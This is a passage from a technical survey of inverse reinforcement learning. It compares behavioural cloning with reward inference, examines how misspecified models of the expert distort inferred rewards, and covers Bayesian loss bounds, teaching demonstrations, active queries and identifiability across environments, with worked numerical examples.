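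A soft-optimal expert acts randomly, and the guarantees for random experts are weaker. Foster and colleagues prove that the loss can shrink no faster than 1/√n in general, and that with a reward at every step, the number of runs needed may grow with the square of T even for a class of two policies. Rajaraman and colleagues' faster rate for random experts holds on average over data sets. Some data sets produce a clone that does better than the expert and others produce one that does worse, and these differences cancel in the average. For any single data set, the faster rate can fail with constant probability.

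So cloning compares better with reward inference than the older bounds suggested. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that cloning is a special case of reward inference, because maximum-likelihood cloning over a class of policies is equivalent to the min-max method over the rewards β log π(a|s), one for each policy π in the class. These are the short-sighted rewards that come from setting f = 0 in Cao and colleagues' formula. Any statistical advantage of inferring a reward must therefore come from a better choice of class or from using the dynamics to work out what a reward implies.

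If the log-odds of the expert's actions are linear in d features, cloning also achieves a rate of d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Which method needs fewer demonstrations then depends on whether the reward or the policy can be described with fewer parameters. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, 63 of the 64 reward weights are identifiable when all runs have the same length, while a policy with separate probabilities for the four moves in each cell has 49,152 free parameters. If the moves never failed and the expert were soft-optimal, the large-sample formula implies that reaching a KL divergence of 0.1 per run would take about 315 demonstrations with the reward model and about 246,000 with the table of probabilities. The policy is simpler to describe when an expert turns right at every junction out of habit, because it needs only one parameter, while a reward that depends only on location may not be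 able to explain the behavior.

A reward class can also help when neither method could reproduce the expert's runs accurately. If the true reward is in the class, the learner only needs to match the expert's feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng showed. Its loss still falls like 1/√n, and the entropy bonus adds further error unless β shrinks as the data grow. But this approach avoids a problem that cloning has with continuous actions. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, others have shown that the errors of a broad class of cloning methods can grow exponentially with the run length in that setting.

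### Demonstrations for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Together they determine the next state, so the only randomness in the environment is the choice of prompt. Given the recorded prompts, the min-max method and maximum likelihood have the same solution, and both are convex in the reward.

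Developers routinely fine-tune language models by behavioural cloning, which maximises the likelihood of each token in the demonstrations. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, this objective is equivalent to that of an existing inverse reinforcement learning method, so a fine-tuned model already contains a reward for every token. Extracting this reward therefore adds no information about the demonstrator beyond what the fine-tuned policy contains. The result agrees with the general equivalence between cloning and short-sighted rewards.

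*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that learns a reward and a policy together. The reward is trained to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own text, and the policy is trained to produce text that the reward can't distinguish from the demonstrations. The paper motivates this partly by the claim that the regret of cloning grows with the square of the run length. Foster and colleagues' analysis weakens that argument, because a language model uses the same parameters for every token. Their bound doesn't grow with the length of the text, even for a stochastic expert, if the reward is a single score with a fixed range for the whole response and the policy class doesn't grow with length either.

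Foster and colleagues tested how a clone's error depends on sequence length in a small text-generation task, where a network had to close a sequence of open brackets of three kinds in the right order. They varied both the length and the number of demonstrations from an expert network. The clone's error increased with length, unlike in their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They attribute the increase to a harder policy rather than compounding mistakes, because a measure of the expert network's complexity also increased with length. They tested only cloning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward model would have needed fewer demonstrations.

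## Demonstrations from experts who make mistakes

Inferring a reward from demonstrations requires deciding which of the expert's actions were mistakes, because an action supports different conclusions about the reward depending on whether the expert intended it. Cloning a policy doesn't require this decision, since the clone repeats the mistakes along with everything else. Every reward inference method so far makes the decision through its model of how the expert chooses actions. If that model is wrong, more trajectories only make the wrong answer more precise, just as an estimate restricted to the wrong class of rewards settles on the best-fitting reward in that class.

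### One unusual choice

Suppose an observer of the four-state example has ten recorded choices at s2, nine going to s1 and one to s3. The expert may like s3 as much as s1, or it may have wanted s1 and slipped. It may also be soft-optimal, meaning its policy gives the less valuable action some probability.

Under the optimal model, the single trip to s3 means that x = z, not just x ≥ z. Under the soft-optimal model, odds of nine to one give x − z = λ log 9, or about 2.20λ. Part of that difference may be sampling noise. If the expert chose s1 with probability 4/5, the true difference would be only 1.39λ, and exactly one trip to s3 in ten would still occur 27 per cent of the time. More recordings would reduce this noise, but all three explanations would still fit if 1,000 choices out of 10,000 went to s3.

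Now suppose the expert values the states at (1, 0.9, 0) and always intends the best move, but slips one time in ten wherever it has a choice. With unlimited recordings, the observer sees odds of nine to one at both s0 and s2. Under the optimal model, x = y = z, so the expert appears indifferent between the states. Under the soft-optimal model, x − z is 2.20λ and x − y is 4.50λ. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the inferred reward is (1, 0, 0.51). This puts s3 well above s2, although the expert values s2 at 0.9 and s3 at 0. Equal odds imply similar stakes under the soft-optimal model, but if we ignore future slips, the choice at s0 matters only a twentieth as much to this expert as the choice at s2.

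### Strong preferences or a steady hand

The value of λ, often called the temperature, is an assumption that we can't check using recordings. Multiplying the reward and λ by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged, because V and Q grow by that factor too and the policy depends only on (Q − V)/λ. For example, the expert goes to s1 with probability 4/5 whether x − z is 1.39 and λ is 1, or x − z is 13.9 and λ is 10.

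A wrong λ therefore changes only the units of the inferred reward if the same λ applies in every state. The slipping expert does not meet this condition because it behaves as if λ were twenty times smaller at s0 than at s2.

### Which wrong models are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far an expert may depart from the assumed model before the conclusions fail. They assume the observer knows the expert's whole policy, so their analysis leaves out sampling noise and states missing from the demonstrations. They judge the inferred reward by whether it makes the same policies optimal as the true reward or, under a second standard, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

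Besides the optimal and soft-optimal models, a third model is the *Boltzmann-rational* expert, which takes actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from the next step on. A soft-optimal expert instead accounts for the randomness of its own future actions. The table shows which errors in the model of the expert are harmless.

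| The observer assumes | Same optimal policies guaranteed for | Same ranking of all policies guaranteed for |
|---|---|---|
| An exactly optimal expert | No departure | No departure |
| A Boltzmann-rational expert | Any expert that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong λ only |
| A soft-optimal expert | A class with no simple description | A wrong λ only |

The slipping expert meets the condition for a Boltzmann-rational observer, who would infer the reward (1, 0, 0.5). Under this reward, going to s1 is still the best move from both s0 and s2, but some suboptimal policies are ranked in the wrong order. For example, a policy that always goes through s2 to s1 earns 0.95 under the true reward, while one that goes straight to s1 60% of the time and otherwise ends up in s3 earns 0.78. Under the inferred reward, they earn 0.5 and 0.7.

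The guarantee about optimal policies is also of limited use. If the expert takes the best actions most often, an observer can find the best policy by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state, without inferring any reward. The guarantee also no longer holds if conditions change.

### Measuring the damage

A model with the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities fails both standards. But a standard of exact agreement doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, but their later work shows that there is no general guarantee of this.

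Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, first needed a suitable distance between rewards. The ordinary distance, which Hong and colleagues had used in 2022, is misleading. The rewards R and 100R express the same preferences but lie far apart, while 0.01R and −0.01R express opposite preferences and lie close together. The *STARC* distance removes such differences in three steps:

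1. For each reward, collect all the rewards that differ from it by potential shaping or by changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same, and take the smallest of them in the least-squares sense.
2. Divide the result by its length.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. The distance also limits the loss from using the wrong reward. If one policy is replaced with another that the inferred reward ranks at least as high, the loss in true return is at most a constant times the distance, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. A matching lower bound shows that some pair of policies has a loss of that order. For the slipping expert, the rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) are 0.41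 apart.

If the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible for any of the three models. Suppose an agent can reach a goal directly or through a stopover, and a new reward function adds 900 to the reward for going to the stopover and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. With γ = 0.9 the changes cancel, so an observer who assumes 0.9 can't tell the new reward from the old one. If the true γ is 0.91, the new reward lowers the detour's value by 10. Scaling up both changes can lower it by any amount.

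This is a worst case over all rewards, including those with very large shaping terms. In the four-state example, where rewards are assigned to states, an observer who assumes γ = 0.51 when the true value is 0.5 gets x − z wrong by only 4 per cent. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward then has to satisfy the restriction.

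Errors in the transition probabilities have the same effect when rewards may depend on the next state. In Skalse and Abate's example, a move to the right on a grid goes straight or along either diagonal with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of the three outcomes, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so an observer who believes these probabilities can't tell the rewards apart. If moves actually always go straight, moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

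Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy, which an observer with a finite sample can't avoid. If x − z is 0.02λ, the soft-optimal expert goes to s1 with probability 0.505, and if it is −0.02λ, with probability 0.495. These two experts have opposite preferences at s2, but an observer needs about 40,000 choices before 0.505 lies two standard errors from one half. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this weakness. Requiring rewards to have a fixed size doesn't help, because shaping alone can make a reward large. Still, for any one expert with real preferences, this error disappears as choices accumulate, but the error from a wrong γ remains.

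### Can the observer learn the model too?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a wrong model of the expert can't be corrected by inferring both the model and the reward from behaviour alone. Their argument doesn't depend on a shortage of data, because they assume the observer has the complete policy and perfect knowledge of the environment.

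An expert can be modeled as a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the expert's skill and biases. The observer knows only the resulting policy, p(R). For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and always return that policy.

Several explanations fit a deterministic expert that goes to s1 from both s0 and s2. It may plan well and like s1. It may want nothing, and act the same way whatever its reward. It may look only one step ahead and get a reward of 1 for each of these moves. Or it may dislike s1 and always choose the worst action for itself. The last explanation reverses both the reward and the planner of the first, so the two predict the same behavior in every environment, and new experiments can't distinguish them.

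Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the perverse ones, however contrived they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and this step adds little to the program, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. The explanations whose planner ignores its input or looks only one step ahead are little longer than that description, so they are nearly the shortest possible. Reversing a sensible explanation adds only about two minus signs to its program.

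The last part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a sensible account of a person is longer than the degenerate ones, because it must contain details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what they will pay for wine less. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a full account of the behaviour wouldn't settle these details. The proofs assume a programming language in which the basic steps are short. But the reversed reward is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

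People judge each other's aims and errors all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and still hope that a few modest ones about the planner and the reward would let data settle the rest. In the middle row of the table above, one such assumption, that the expert takes the best actions most often, rules out the reversed explanation. This assumption determines what is best in the recorded environment, but not how the alternatives compare.

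### Experts with a known margin of error

Another modest assumption limits how much return the expert loses through mistakes, without specifying what the mistakes are. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists this among the kinds of feedback from which one can learn a reward. Given a limit t, the compatible rewards are those under which the expert's return is within t of the best possible.

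The condition covers slips, habits and biases. On its own, it makes the feasible set larger. For example, the expert falls 0.05 short of optimal under the reward (0.6, 0.5, 0.8), so this reward is feasible if the expert may lose up to 0.1, but not if the expert must be optimal.

Imperfect experts become useful when the observer has several. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, start from one optimal expert and add others, each known to lose at most ξ relative to the optimal one from every state. As before, let A(s,a) be the amount by which an action that the optimal expert avoids is worse than its own. Each additional expert then contributes the condition

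E[A(s0,a0) + γA(s1,a1) + γ²A(s2,a2) + …] ≤ ξ, from every starting state,

where the expectation follows the additional expert and s0, s1 and s2 now stand for its first three states. The optimal expert shows which actions are worse, and the others show that some of them aren't much worse.

In the four-state example, suppose a second expert goes through s2 to s3 and loses at most 0.2 from any state. This means x − z ≤ 0.2 from s2 and x − (y + z)/2 ≤ 0.2 from s0. Adding this expert reduces the compatible share of the cube from a third to about a twentieth. It rules out the reward (1, 0, 0) but not (1, 0.9, 0.8), whereas the optimal expert's policy is compatible with both. The second expert would have added no information if it had behaved like the first, or if its ξ had been so large that any behaviour would satisfy it.

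Poiani and colleagues draw their samples from a generative model rather than from recorded runs. They prove that learning from an optimal expert and additional suboptimal ones requires more samples than learning from the optimal expert alone. They also prove that sampling every state and action equally often achieves the best possible rate when the additional experts perform close enough to the optimum.

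One reason for the extra difficulty is that the condition depends on the size of each action probability when the expert is worse, but not when it is optimal. If the second expert goes from s2 to s3 with probability q and otherwise to s1, it loses q(x − z) at s2, so x − z can be as large as ξ/q. With ξ = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the limit is 0.5. After 100 queries, the standard error of the estimate of q is 0.03, and an error of that size changes the calculated limit to 0.38 or 0.71.

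### No optimal expert at all

In many applications nobody is optimal. In May 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, asked when several imperfect demonstrators can stand in for an optimal one. They describe each demonstrator k by its *occupancy* d_k, the share of its discounted time that it spends on each state and action. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions, so the return is r·d_k. Each demonstrator has a declared limit ε_k, and the feasible set contains the rewards with

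max over policies of r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every k.

A linear programme can search the set, as with a single optimal expert. The main assumption is that none of the limits excludes a reward that the observer hopes to recover. The theory also assumes that every occupancy is known exactly.

Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of feasible rewards but cannot enlarge it. If the earlier demonstrators have visited a set Z of state-action pairs and the new one spends a share α of its time outside Z, the set must shrink whenever the limit on the new demonstrator's shortfall in return is below α/|Z|. To see this, let every pair in Z earn 1/|Z| and all other pairs earn 0. The earlier demonstrators get the highest possible return, so this reward is feasible for them. The new demonstrator falls short by α/|Z|, which exceeds its limit, so adding it rules the reward out.

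Kim and colleagues judge whether the demonstrators suffice by the *gap*, which is the largest shortfall that the unseen optimal policy has under any reward in the feasible set. If the gap is zero, the optimal policy is optimal under every remaining reward. Their first theorem bounds the gap above by ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε, where d* is the optimal occupancy, d is any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancies, and ε is the same average of their limits. The demonstrators therefore suffice if they are nearly optimal on average.

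The second theorem is meant for groups that are far from optimal but cover different skills. Call a reward bad if the optimal policy falls short by more than δ under it. For every bad reward r̃, the theorem asks for a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that makes d* optimal, such that

- the demonstrator's shortfall under r′ lies between ε_k − δ and ε_k, and
- d* outperforms the demonstrator by more under r̃ than under r′.

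The gap is then at most δ. Under r̃, the demonstrator's shortfall is the sum of d*'s shortfall, which is more than δ, and the amount by which d* outperforms the demonstrator, which is more than ε_k − δ. This sum exceeds ε_k, so the demonstrator's limit rules out r̃.

This condition is harder to meet than it looks. If a reward is positive only for an action that the optimal policy never takes, and zero otherwise, the optimal policy receives no reward. It then can't outperform any demonstrator, so the second requirement fails. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a gap smaller than the largest share of time that any policy could spend on such an action.

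A small example shows that the demonstrators can still be informative. At each step the agent gets one of three questions at random and answers it rightly or wrongly. The true reward gives 1/3 for each right answer. Three demonstrators each know two of the answers, so each falls short of the optimum by 1/9, which is also their declared limit. The gap is 1/3 with one demonstrator, the largest possible, 2/9 with two, and 1/6 with all three. Here the first theorem only bounds the gap by 7/9, and the second gives no bound below 1/3.

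If each demonstrator knew only one answer, the limits would have to be 2/9, and the feasible set would include the reward for answering wrongly. The demonstrators would do better under that reward than under the true one. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed reward again, and limiting the size of the mistakes doesn't exclude it when most answers are mistakes. Kim and colleagues can exclude it by also assuming that some baseline policy is much worse than the demonstrators. They choose the reward in the feasible set under which the demonstrators outperform that baseline by the most.

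They also show that for any δ > 0, finitely many demonstrators are enough if the condition of their second theorem holds for every reward with a shortfall of at least δ. A demonstrator that rules out one reward also rules out a neighbourhood of rewards around it. The rewards with a shortfall of at least δ form a closed and bounded set, so finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. The argument requires only that, for each of these rewards, some available demonstrator rules it out, so it doesn't depend on the demanding condition. It fails at δ = 0 because rewards with a positive shortfall come arbitrarily close to harmless ones. It also doesn't give the number of demonstrators needed, and that number is of demonstrators with known occupancies, not of recorded runs.

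Kim and colleagues used sampled trajectories in their experiments. In the first, each demonstrator knew one of 20 hidden shortcuts on a 20 × 20 grid, and the researchers estimated each demonstrator's occupancy from 100 runs of 40 steps. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's average shortfall under the chosen reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method fitted to the pooled runs, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second experiment, they trained a reward model on arithmetic tool calls by five demonstrators, each of whom could use one tool. The model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

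Kim and colleagues attribute these gains to the coverage described in their second theorem. On the grid, however, an agent can walk to a central cell and repeat the shortcut action there forever, even though the cell has no shortcut and the action does nothing. The agent would spend about 60 per cent of its discounted time doing this, and the optimal policy never does it, so the theorem does not guarantee a gap below about 0.6. The improvement must come partly from the rule for choosing a reward within the set.

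The method also needs the limits ε_k, which people rarely know. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. A limit that is too loose leaves more rewards in the set, while one that is too tight can remove the true reward. In the example with three questions, setting the limit to 0.10 instead of 0.11 removes it, and more recordings of the same demonstrators would not bring it back.

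## Measuring and reducing the ambiguity that remains

Kim and colleagues' limits separate feasible rewards from infeasible ones but don't show which feasible rewards are likely. Someone who wants to act on an inferred reward needs to know how much could still go wrong and which new data would help most.

### A probability for each reward

Ramachandran and Amir proposed *Bayesian* inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. The observer starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over rewards that expresses what the observer believes before seeing any data. The recorded actions then raise the probability of rewards that explain them well and lower that of the others. In the version that Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, the probability of the recorded actions D under a reward R is

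P(D|R) = Π [exp(cQ*(s,a)) / Σ exp(cQ*(s,b))],

where the product runs over the recorded state-action pairs, the sum runs over the actions b available in s, and Q* is the optimal Q-value under R. This is the Boltzmann-rational expert with c = 1/λ. An expert with c = 0 acts at random, and one with a very large c is almost exactly optimal. Multiplying P(D|R) by the prior and rescaling gives the *posterior*, P(R|D).

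In the four-state example, suppose the prior is uniform over the unit cube, the expert is almost exactly optimal, and every run goes from s0 to s1. The posterior is then uniform over the 5/12 of the cube that is compatible with such a run. The observer's probability that s3 is better than s1 falls from 1/2 to 1/5, because under many rewards with z > x the expert would have gone through s2. Further runs from s0 leave it at 1/5, and only observing a choice at s2 could settle which state is better.

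Most problems have no such formula, so the observer draws samples from the posterior by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk through the possible rewards that spends time near each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Every step requires solving the agent's planning problem for a new reward, which takes a lot of computation in large environments. But the method can use incomplete runs or isolated state-action pairs.

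### From likely rewards to a bound on the loss

Brown and Niekum use these samples to judge a policy before anyone deploys it. For each sampled reward, they compute how far the policy's expected return falls short of the best possible return. They then sort the shortfalls to estimate the *value at risk*. At the 95 per cent level, this is the loss that the policy exceeds with a posterior probability of 5 per cent. They fix the scale of the rewards by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to 1.

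Suppose an agent in the four-state example starts in s2 and plans to go to s1. It loses z − x if s3 is better than s1 and nothing otherwise. Under the posterior above, the loss exceeds t with probability (1 − 2t)³/5, so the value at risk is 0.19 at the 95 per cent level and 0.32 at the 99 per cent level. The worst compatible reward, (0.5, 0, 1), gives a loss of 0.5.

A finite number of samples gives only an approximate percentile, so Brown and Niekum choose a loss slightly higher in the sorted list. With 1,000 samples, they would take the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the bound is at least the true value at risk. The calculation treats the samples as independent, although successive steps of a random walk are not. The confidence level also accounts only for error from sampling the posterior, not for a wrong prior or a wrong model of the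 expert.

They tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight kinds of terrain, γ = 0.9, and moves that went sideways 30 per cent of the time. The policies came from Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. The table compares the average bounds with the one that follows from Syed and Schapire's analysis.

| Bound on the policy's loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Grids where it held |
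|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 95% level | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Value at risk, 99% level | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

With these weights, the rewards of two cells differ by at most 1, so no policy can lose more than 10. The figures in the last row therefore rule out no possible loss. Syed and Schapire's bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, but it holds for every permitted reward, while the Bayesian bound holds only for most of the rewards that are likely under the posterior. Brown and Niekum also drew the true rewards from the uniform distribution they used as the prior, so the test could not show what happens when the prior is wrong.

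In the four-state example, changing the prior density of z from uniform to 2z, which makes high values more likely, raises the posterior probability that s3 is better than s1 from 1/5 to 1/3. It also raises the value at risk at the 95 per cent level from 0.19 to 0.25. More runs from s0 would not bring observers with these two priors into agreement.

Setting c too high, which means trusting the demonstrator too much, can also make the bound too low. In a second test, the demonstrator took a random action 20 per cent of the time. With c above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were accurate and tighter than a worst-case bound based on features. With c = 50, the method treated the random actions as deliberate, and the bound was often lower than the true loss.

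The worst-case bound in that comparison is the largest difference between the demonstrator and the policy in any one feature expectation. Brown and Niekum show that this bound can be badly misleading. They used a single 100-step recording of safe driving, in which the demonstrator changed lanes at random and never hit another car, and ranked three policies by each bound.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Value at risk, 95% level |
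|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because it spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, and some conceivable reward penalises that heavily. The posterior assigns such a reward little probability, since the demonstrator's actions suggest that the reward depends on collisions and not on lanes.

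One can also change a policy to reduce its value at risk. Brown and Niekum did this on a small grid where a single demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. Under the most likely reward, red cells were only slightly worse, and the optimal policy sometimes crossed them. When Brown and Niekum changed one action at a time to lower the 99 per cent value at risk, the resulting policy avoided red cells.

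### Demonstrations chosen to teach

If the bound is too high, the observer needs more data, but only some runs would lower it. In the four-state example, another hundred runs from s0 would leave the 95 per cent value at risk at 0.19, whereas a single run that starts in s2 and goes to s1 would reduce it to zero.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how few demonstrations a teacher who knows the reward needs to give. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), starts from the linear inequalities that define the feasible set for the teacher's policy and removes the redundant ones. It then finds the inequalities that each possible demonstration implies, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most inequalities not yet covered. In the four-state example, the expert's policy gives two inequalities, x ≥ y and x ≥ z. A run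 from s0 and a run from s2 together cover both, so these two demonstrations constrain the reward as much as the full policy does.

An earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes (2012) instead picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of the compatible set, but small volume is a poor measure of certainty. If the teacher shows two equally good actions in the same state, the two inequalities become an equation, and the compatible set becomes a flat slice with zero volume. The algorithm then stops, even if the slice contains many different rewards. On 20 random grids with eight features, the most thorough version of the volume method chose about 8 state-action pairs, and the resulting policies took a wrong action in 19 per cent of states. SCOT chose about 17 pairs, and the error rate was below 1 per cent. SCOT took about a second to run, and the volume method took almost three hours.

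A learner can gain more from such demonstrations if it knows that somebody chose them. Most methods treat recordings as random draws from the expert's policy, so they infer nothing from a missing demonstration. Brown and Niekum's BIO-IRL multiplies the usual likelihood by a factor that favours rewards under which the chosen demonstrations would have been good teaching. In their example, a chain of states has orange, white and black features, and one short demonstration fits several orders of preference. If the teacher had preferred black to everything else, a longer run from the far left to the far right would have shown this better. The learner therefore infers that the teacher likes orange and black equally. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards, BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian inference. However, it assumes that the teacher chose well, so a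 demonstrator who preferred black but didn't think of the longer run would mislead the learner.

### Questions at chosen states

In practice the observer doesn't know the reward, so it can't use SCOT to choose demonstrations, but it can ask the expert what to do in a particular state. In 2009, Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed asking about the state where the expert's action is most uncertain under the posterior, as measured by entropy. After many runs from s0, the observer in the four-state example knows the expert's choice at s0 but gives probability 4/5 to the expert choosing s1 at s2, so it asks about s2 next.

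Risk depends on how much a mistake would matter as well as on how uncertain the observer is about the best action. Suppose the observer thinks two actions in one state are equally likely to be best, but choosing the wrong one lowers the return by only 0.01. In another state, the observer is 90 per cent sure of the best action, but a mistake lowers the return by 5. An observer following the entropy rule asks about the first state. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes queries that aim to reduce the value at risk instead, which would lead the observer to ask about the second.

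Brown and Niekum compared these rules on 100 random 10 × 10 grids, using SCOT's sequence as an approximation to the best possible questions. All the active rules performed similarly at first. With more queries, the entropy rule became no better than asking at random, consistent with what Lopes and colleagues had found in complex domains. The value-at-risk rule performed almost as well as SCOT, even though only SCOT has access to the true reward.

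*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples of active learning in a single environment with statistical guarantees. Lindner and colleagues (2022) use confidence sets over feasible rewards to guide exploration, and Bajgar and colleagues (2025) prove PAC guarantees for Bayesian queries at chosen states. But no method limited to a single environment can distinguish between rewards that give the same policy there.

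### A second environment

The agent in the earlier example presses a left button to go to room A and a right button to go to room B. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, it presses left 80 per cent of the time. This behaviour fits either a reward of 2.77 for each period in A or a reward of 1.39 for each press of the left button.

Now the observer rewires the buttons and sees the agent press right 80 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues' formula gives the extra reward for pressing left as log 4 − D/2 under the old wiring and D/2 − log 4 under the new, where D is the value of A minus the value of B. D is the same under both wirings because, in each case, the agent presses left as often in A as in B. The two expressions are equal only if D = 2 log 4 ≈ 2.77. The extra reward for pressing left is then zero, so the agent likes being in A.

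In general, the reward has to satisfy the formula in both environments:

f₁(s) + λ log π₁(a|s) − γ₁E₁[f₁(s′)] = f₂(s) + λ log π₂(a|s) − γ₂E₂[f₂(s′)].

With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for the 2n unknown values of f₁ and f₂. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equations without their two log terms hold only when f₁ or f₂ is constant. They prove that two soft-optimal experts with the same reward, one in each environment of such a pair, determine the reward up to a constant. Two different discount factors can also do this. In the original rooms, the agent with γ = 0.9 would press left 92 per cent of the time. The log-odds rise from 1.39 to 2.50 as γ rises by 0.4, and dividing the rise in log-odds by the rise in γ gives 2.77 again.

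*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into one that a computer can check. For each action a, the paper places the matrices I − γ₁P_a and I − γ₂P̃_a side by side, where P_a and P̃_a contain the transition probabilities in the two environments. It then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix. The experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the two wirings of the rooms, the matrix has rank 3, which meets the condition. All 100 pairs of random environments that Rolland and colleagues generated, each with 18 states and 5 actions, also met it.

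Passing the test doesn't guarantee an accurate reward when the observer has only estimates of the policies. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can be badly conditioned, so small errors in the policies become large errors in the reward. For example, if the estimated change in log-odds is off by 0.1, the inferred reward is off by 0.25 when the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9, and by 10 when they are 0.5 and 0.51.

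Errors in the transition probabilities can also make an unsuitable pair of environments seem suitable. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another rank, to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. Here ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. For the rewired rooms, the singular value is 1 and the condition holds for any ε below 1. For the original rooms with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51, the condition holds only for ε below about 0.009.

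### Rewards that no environment reveals

Part of the state, such as the weather or a market price, may change independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward then cannot be identified, even up to a constant, from any number of experts in however many such environments. An agent may enjoy sunshine, but it can do nothing to get more, so this preference never affects its choices. Only environments in which the agent can influence the weather would help.

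However, the observer may not need to know about the sunshine. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with two experts gives an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow the set of compatible rewards further. They tested this on a grid with 400 states where a random wind pushes the agent. The reward was never identifiable, but after watching four experts under different wind distributions, the observer could find an optimal policy for any other wind distribution, and further experts gave no more information.

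Their second example is a model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity varies at random. It also has 400 states, so identifying the reward from two experts would require a rank of 799, but the actual rank is 552. The recovered rewards still led to an optimal policy in a third environment where productivity was much more variable. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, two experts were enough to determine the weights exactly. The assumption leaves out a direct reward for productivity, which couldn't be inferred from the firm's behaviour.

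### Designing environments for an optimal expert

An exactly optimal expert doesn't reveal how strong its preferences are, so the observer usually needs more than two environments to identify the reward. Amin and Singh show how to do this efficiently when the reward depends only on the state and the experimenter can create any transitions between states.

The first stage finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the expert either stay or move to the other state in the pair. The expert's policy shows which state it prefers in each pair, so each environment eliminates half of the remaining candidates for the best state. After about log₂ d environments, only one of the d states is left. The same procedure finds the worst state.

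In the second stage, the expert can stay in a state or accept a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. On a scale where the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has 1, the expert stays if the state's reward exceeds p. Suppose s1 is best, s3 is worst and the reward in s2 is 0.9. The expert stays in s2 when p is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, but gambles when p is 0.9375. After these four environments, the observer knows the reward is between 0.875 and 0.9375. Each state can have its own p, so a single environment halves the interval for every state.

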